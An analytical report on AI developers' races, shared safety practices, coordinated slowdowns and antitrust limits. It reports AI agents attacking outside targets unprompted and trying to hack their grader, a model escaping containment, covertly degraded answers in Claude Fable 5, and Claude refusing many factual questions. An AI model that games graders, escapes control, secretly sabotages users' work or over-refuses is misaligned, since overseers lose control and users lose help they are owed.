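In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how pairs of people behave in a repeated race, and analyzed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

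Players who won or tied also faced their own risk of a setback, which rose with their proportion of Unsafe choices to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% chose Unsafe about equally often, and players' attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices. The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and had expected attitudes to risk to help explain their choices.

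The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players responded to their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. For example, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, a bigger lead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

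The experiment can't show whether rivals become more careful when one's accident would hurt them all, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players also had no customers to win, no research to share and no board to answer to. But companies plausibly respond to each other's moves as the players did. Anthropic's revised scaling policy uses similar logic by making some pauses depend on whether the company has a lead. If developers do behave this way, one that visibly slows down may persuade a rival to slow down too, and one that hurries may lead others to hurry in turn.

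### What happens when rivals copy a safety practice

The race to the top depends on rivals copying a developer's safety practices, but once they have copied one, it no longer sets the developer apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how the copying happens. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

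A company interested only in money might not want to share its safety practices with rivals. Suppose a practice costs developer B 1 a year and brings in an extra 3 a year until rivals adopt it. If they adopt it after one year, B gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in each later year, so its net gain is zero by the end of the third year. B may be unable to drop the practice by then, because customers have come to expect it from every developer. If rivals instead take three years to copy it, B gains 6 before they do. A purely commercial developer would therefore prefer practices that are hard to copy and would keep its methods secret.

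Anthropic publishes a lot of its safety research, which makes it easier for rivals to copy. That is some evidence that it wants more than an advantage over them, although publishing also helps it attract researchers and impress customers.

A company can also keep its reputation after losing a particular advantage. Volvo let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt for free. These belts are now standard in cars, and people still associate Volvo with safety. A developer that is regularly first with new safety practices might benefit in the same way, as long as buyers remember that it was first.

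Amodei's account of recruiting is credible but hard to check, since he has an interest in the strategy's success and outsiders cannot hear what candidates tell other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and that this leads other companies to overestimate the practice's importance.

Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that Anthropic tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead also encourages them to build more powerful models faster. Amodei accepts this tension. He thinks the race to the top works better for the leading company, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If rivals copy Anthropic's tests but also hurry to match its latest model, their risk of an accident could go up or down. Amodei believes the overall effect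 has been good, while Mowshowitz thinks even the best current safety practices are far from adequate.

### Research, warnings and joint tests

Some help requires very little of a developer. If B discovers that criminals are using a new trick to get past its safeguards, it can warn A in an afternoon. The warning may prevent an accident that would have hurt both companies, and it doesn't make B's product any worse.

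Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to share safety information. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and worrying new capabilities. The announcement was good publicity, but individual warnings mostly stay private. A company earns no public credit for a private warning, so concern about a common danger better explains why it would send one. Outsiders also can't tell how many warnings the members send, or whether they hold back the most useful ones.

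In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but gave more wrong answers.

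The exercise took some staff time at both companies and risked embarrassing them. It also gave them information they could not easily have got otherwise, because a developer's own tests tend to miss problems its researchers have not thought of. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could only help prevent accidents with later ones. Neither company came out clearly ahead, and both could present themselves as responsible.

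At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. It said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. But it said it would continue to give OpenAI access for safety testing, so it was still willing to help a competitor find dangerous behavior.

That distinction is harder to maintain when the same research both prevents accidents and improves the product, as with a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. If B gives such a method to A, B may lose customers, which is a much greater loss than an afternoon's work.

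### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It did not put the model on general sale. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic. Anthropic did not name OpenAI as a partner.

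Project Glasswing did little to make other developers' models safer, but it could reduce the damage those models cause. If a bank's software has fewer flaws, an attacker will have more trouble breaking in with any company's model. That protects Anthropic from some of the consequences of a rival's carelessness, even if the rival never cooperates.

Anthropic offered the partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, which was less than 1% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It also gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model more widely that spring. In return, many large companies tried its best model, and news coverage presented Anthropic as both extremely capable and careful. The shared interest in avoiding accidents and the good publicity both favored the program, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety when the two conflict.

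### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

A developer gives up more by slowing down than by sharing a warning, and for years the companies had said that none of them could slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan.

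OpenAI then had an accident that might have helped Anthropic. A large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside targets without being asked to. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts many of the world's openly available AI models. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the group tried to hack the system grading its work. The incident caused little economic damage and hurt nobody.

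Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the OpenAI incident as the failure of one company, although a safety-branded developer could have told customers that OpenAI's carelessness caused it. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he thought every leading developer should act as if OpenAI's had been its own. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

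Amodei described the incident as a problem for the whole industry, which made it harder for Anthropic's salespeople to use it against OpenAI. He also increased the chance of new rules for everyone, including Anthropic. A developer would do this if it feared a shared disaster more than it wanted a rival's customers. It was also prudent, because journalists would have found Anthropic's own incidents if the company had claimed to be immune.

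Amodei published the essay on September 12, 2026, and proposed a plan in three steps:

1. Each leading developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support.

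Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, both backed its CEO's essay on the day it appeared, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported a slowdown. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman said that giving more attention to safety would have drawbacks but would be worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. His argument appeals to developers' shared fate, since he was worried about confidence in American developers generally, not only in OpenAI.

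### Did the agreement cost anyone anything?

OpenAI had started to slow down before Amodei's essay appeared. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was running it. The day before the essay appeared, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to employees about coordinating a pause with rivals.

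OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan. The same chips can be used to train models and serve customers, so a company short of chips gives up less by postponing training. This makes the pause weaker evidence of what OpenAI would sacrifice for safety, though it does not show that the company's concern was insincere.

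Anthropic's lead also made a slowdown attractive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. If all developers slow down together, the leader stays ahead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for rivals to accept the plan, but it also means that Anthropic would give up little by following it. Musk and Hassabis gave up just as little by supporting the plan, because praising an essay does not oblige a company to delay anything.

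Letting evaluators into the company is a modest burden and a fairly good test of the race to the top. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI had followed its rival within about a month, whereas Meta once took 17 months to publish a safety framework.

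OpenAI's quick response fits Amodei's theory, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. By then, the White House had also called for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI needed to restore trust after its own incident. The two companies' terms also differ, since Anthropic can ask METR only for narrow redactions, while OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

Anthropic made its largest sacrifice on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its control over the model's behavior. He said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100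 employees were moving to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

A delayed release could cost Anthropic a lot. At its November run rate of $81 billion a year, Anthropic earns about $9.3 billion in six weeks. If its next model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $930 million, more than nine times what the company offered in free use through Project Glasswing. The actual cost depends on how good the model is and on what competitors release in the meantime.

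Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, but they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters figures that Parekh cites. Investors may have thought that a reputation for being careful was worth more than six weeks, or that the rules Amodei proposed would suit Anthropic. One morning's price for shares that had traded for 11 days is weak evidence for either explanation.

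A delay at Anthropic helps prevent an accident at OpenAI only if OpenAI learns of it and concludes that it can take more time without falling behind. Askell and colleagues make the related point that companies build trust by being open about their intentions and actions. A secret delay would have made Anthropic's own model safer but given no other developer a reason to slow down, so the publicity around Anthropic's delay is poor evidence that the company acted for the sake of publicity.

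Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people and for shared safety standards. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI slowed down in response to its own failures, while Anthropic says it did so as a precaution. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

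Anthropic also began to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help improve its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. The difference of 46 to 76 days gives a rough idea of how much longer he would have Anthropic wait if its rivals had to wait too.

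## When do safety policies harm competitors?

Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits, though for a shorter period, so it would have less to change than a developer that doesn't wait at all. Some critics suspect that Anthropic supports safety policies partly for this kind of advantage. They think the company can gain by weakening its rivals as well as by being safer.

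### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit from anything that makes its competitors' products more expensive to supply, even if its own costs also rise, as long as they rise by less.

Suppose developer B and its rivals all charge $10 for the same amount of AI service, which costs B $8 to provide. A new safety rule adds $3 to the rivals' costs but only $1 to B's, because B already does most of what the rule requires. The rivals raise their price to $13. B can now undercut them at $12 and earn $3 on each sale instead of $2. Its customers pay $2 more than before.

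Fixed costs have a similar effect on small firms. An outside audit costing $10 million a year would take about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

A rule that harms competitors can still be worth having. If the rule in the example prevents enough accidents, the public is better off despite the higher price. A firm that wants the safety benefit without gaining an advantage over its rivals can make it cheaper for them to comply, as Volvo did with its seat-belt patent. Anthropic does something similar when it publishes safety research.

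### Did Anthropic seek rules that favor it?

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or one company in it, gets regulators to serve its interests. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, and start-up investors have their own reasons to want lighter rules.

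California had enacted the best-known of the state laws two weeks earlier, with Anthropic's support. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares the start-ups Sacks wanted to protect. Anthropic had first published a framework in 2023 and could comply cheaply, but so could OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had also published frameworks by then, so the law did little to raise any major rival's costs. Sacks has a better case about state regulation as a whole, because a start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers it needs to follow different rules in dozens of states.

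Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei publicly rebutted the charge a week later. Some of the rules Anthropic supports would slow its own growth. The waiting period Amodei wants in law is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Anthropic also sells to start-ups, so it would lose sales if regulation ruined them.

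Anthropic's positions have also brought it trouble that its competitors avoided, including the Pentagon's blacklisting and the export restrictions on two of its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company expects more of this. Its prospectus lists the risks of investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and enforcement that similar rivals might not face. A company whose main aim was to win over regulators would probably have changed course by then, but Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. The backlash is good evidence that any strategy of winning over regulators has worked badly in Washington. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, since a company can seek favorable rules and fail to get them.

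Sacks could have made a stronger argument about computer chips. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) cites a January 2025 newspaper article in which Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Such controls weaken Chinese developers directly, no matter how careful those developers become. Amodei says he wants to keep authoritarian governments from gaining the most powerful AI. The position has also been a disadvantage to Anthropic, because it led to a public quarrel with the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers depend on.

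### The disputed safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the card's original version that caused an immediate outcry. According to the passage, the model would still answer requests for help developing leading language models, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful. The restricted work included designing specialized chips and building the systems that train large models.

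According to the passage, Anthropic could reword the request before it reached the model, adjust the model's internal activity to change its behavior, or alter its answers with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic would not tell the user. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Fable 5's other special safeguards, which covered biology, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model, visibly passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who develops open AI models, described the visible biology and cybersecurity filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's principles. He called the hidden safeguard "appalling".

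The secrecy would have been a serious problem for researchers. If a university team had asked Fable 5 to improve its training method and the result had performed poorly, the team could not have known whether the idea was bad or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a related worry that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably.

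Late on June 10, Anthropic ended the secrecy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one could be narrower, interfering with fewer legitimate requests, and would let the company release the model sooner.

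The restriction remained. According to the revised *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 now passed these requests to the latest Opus model and told the user. By default, developers who connected their own software to Claude would get a refusal with a reason.

Anthropic's stated purpose also stayed the same. The company was concerned about speeding up AI development in general, and about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It added that its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Those concerns are about safety and the terms are about business, and the same filter serves both. A later heading in the revised card calls the original version "our competitive use safeguards", which at least shows that people at Anthropic thought of it partly in terms of competition.

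The secrecy looks worse because the system card also describes how Anthropic, before releasing the model, assessed the danger that Claude might, on its own initiative, undermine research at other leading developers. Anthropic deliberately did a mild version of this with the hidden safeguard. It did disclose the policy, but on page 13 of a very long document.

### Who the safeguard would have hurt

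Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic let its own staff use its best model for leading AI research while denying it to others. He thought the most powerful models would keep improving and Anthropic would gain power over everyone else (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). This is a strong objection to the safety rationale because, if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, a limit that exempts the leading developer leaves much of the danger in place.

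OpenAI and Google would have lost relatively little, because their researchers can use their own companies' models. Academics and smaller developers without a comparable model would have lost more. They are less likely than OpenAI or Google to build a dangerous system soon, so the safeguard was poorly aimed if its main purpose was safety. But a well-funded newcomer, or a foreign developer with few safeguards, might well have used Fable 5 to catch up.

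The Executive Brief's *Anthropic reroutes “Fable 5” dev requests to a worse model, after backlash* reports that Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, thinks Anthropic would find the restrictions hard to defend as purely about safety unless it explicitly targeted risky organizations. But naming those organizations would mean publicly judging competitors, and a named company could get access through someone else's account. Anthropic could instead offer full access to any developer that met published safety standards, as it does for some biologists and security specialists.

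*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic has "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from building leading models with Fable, even if they are simply competitive. It considers only the secrecy a serious mistake. Companies routinely refuse to help their competitors, and customers rarely complain. Anthropic attracted more suspicion because it gave a safety reason for something that a company indifferent to safety might also have done.

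### Ben Thompson's argument about sincere belief

The business analyst Ben Thompson thinks Anthropic's safety reasons are sincere, which worries him more than a pretense would. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. The morning after Fable 5's release, Thompson had written that an analyst would see the limits as a hard-nosed decision to cut off would-be competitors, while Anthropic's supporters would see them as a regrettable safety measure (quoted in Reece, 2026).

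Thompson argues that if competing models become interchangeable, their prices will fall and developers may never recover what they spent. To avoid this, a developer needs to deal directly with users, replacing the software companies that now build products on its models. It also needs records of how people use its models to improve them. Thompson expects Anthropic to pursue both aims in the name of safety, by restricting other companies' access to its models and keeping more of those companies' data.

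Employees who believe they are protecting humanity will support such policies wholeheartedly, which a cynical company could not expect from its staff. Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users, as they often are. But people can choose not to buy a phone, and Thompson fears the same confidence in a company trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

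Anthropic's rule of keeping customers' data for 30 days became an early test of this argument. The company said it would not train models on the data, but Thompson predicted that it eventually would unless the rule drove away many customers. Instead, Anthropic relaxed the rule in September, which Thompson attributed to its need for money and strong competition from OpenAI. The company's belief in its mission evidently did not make it ignore its customers.

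Anthropic has a commercial reason to listen to large customers, because they can take their business to OpenAI. Start-ups and researchers who compete with Anthropic, or might do so later, have less reassurance, since a small research group has much less influence. Critics got Anthropic to make the Fable 5 limits visible within two days, but not to remove them.

Thompson's theory is hard to test when a decision serves both safety and profit, as it did with Fable 5. Cases where the two conflict are more informative. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract and delayed training its next model, and a company that used safety only as an excuse would have had little reason to do either. Thompson does not claim that Anthropic is insincere, so these decisions do not refute the argument, but they show that sincere belief can also lead the company to act against its commercial interests.

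### How to tell protection from exclusion

Motives are often mixed, as in a dispute over American building standards. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on a proposal to approve plastic pipes for wiring in its electrical code. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The concern that the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire had some scientific basis. A jury still found that the largest of these companies had broken antitrust law by subverting the process, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

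The jury accepted that the producer acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the plastic was unsafe, but this did not excuse its conduct. Outsiders can likewise look beyond the sincerity of an AI safety policy's supporters and consider whether the policy also burdens the developer that supports it, whether a careful rival could comply, and whether anyone else can check how the policy works.

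| Policy | Does Anthropic bear the cost too? | Could a careful rival comply? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Fable 5 limits | Very little | No | No |
| Revised Fable 5 limits | Very little | No | Partly, since users see each refusal |
| California's safety law | Yes | Yes | Partly, through published frameworks |
| Waiting 60–90 days before using new models in research | Yes | Yes | Only with access inside each company |
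| Chip export controls on China | Somewhat, through its relations with Nvidia | No, if it is Chinese | Partly |

By these measures, the California law looks protective and the original Fable 5 limits look exclusionary. The waiting period is harder to classify. It would bind Anthropic, but it might harm a lagging developer more, because that developer needs to improve its models faster than the leader does.

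A policy can also exclude rivals and still be right. If a Chinese developer were likely to cause a catastrophe, denying it chips would protect people, even though the developer could do nothing to qualify for them. But supporters of such a policy need strong evidence of the danger, because they don't bear the same burden as the companies they exclude.

### What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

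American law treats a company's own decision very differently from an agreement with its competitors. A company acting alone can usually choose whom to deal with, unless it has a monopoly or is close to one. Courts rarely find a monopoly when a company has less than half of a market, and usually look for a much larger share. Estimates of Anthropic's share of business spending on AI models range from about a third to just over half, so a lawsuit over the Fable 5 limits would face a serious obstacle.

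Agreements are riskier because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google privately agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from and the companies could avoid undercutting one another. Courts condemn some agreements to limit supply without considering the reasons for them. Customers could sue for three times their losses, and executives could in principle go to prison.

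A safety motive does not necessarily make an agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Regulators also have reason to distrust companies that agree on the pace of safety work. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

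Courts are more lenient toward cooperation that leaves each company free to compete. Developers can usually warn one another about attackers or agree on a method for testing models, as long as they don't also discuss prices or release dates. In such cases, courts weigh the benefits against any harm to competition.

Developers can also ask the government to slow everyone down. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law generally does not punish companies for lobbying, even if they hope to damage their competitors. So even if Sacks's accusation were true, the conduct he described would be legal. The rule also means that a developer faces less legal risk in campaigning for a mandatory pause than in agreeing to a voluntary one.

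Existing law offers several forms of the government support that Amodei, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", thought some coordination would need:

- Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. A favorable answer does not stop customers from suing.
- Under a 1984 law that Congress later extended, companies that register a joint research project, and bodies that register their work on technical standards, face ordinary damages instead of triple ones. Courts must also consider the benefits of what they did.
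- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and give them a defense against antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The last comes closest to what a coordinated slowdown would need, because it can cover an agreement about what companies produce. The government must also supervise the agreement and find that no plan less harmful to competition would work. Applying the law to AI would still strain its purpose, which is mainly to get companies to produce more of something in an emergency.

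Officials would also have to trust the developers they exempted. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, told followers in June that Anthropic's "secret sabotage" had greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies hype safety to justify monopolistic behavior, as Goldman reports. The Fable 5 limits involved no agreement between companies, but they gave opponents of an exemption an example of a developer using a safety argument to restrict what possible competitors could do with its best model. Anthropic had at first planned not to tell those competitors when it was restricting them.
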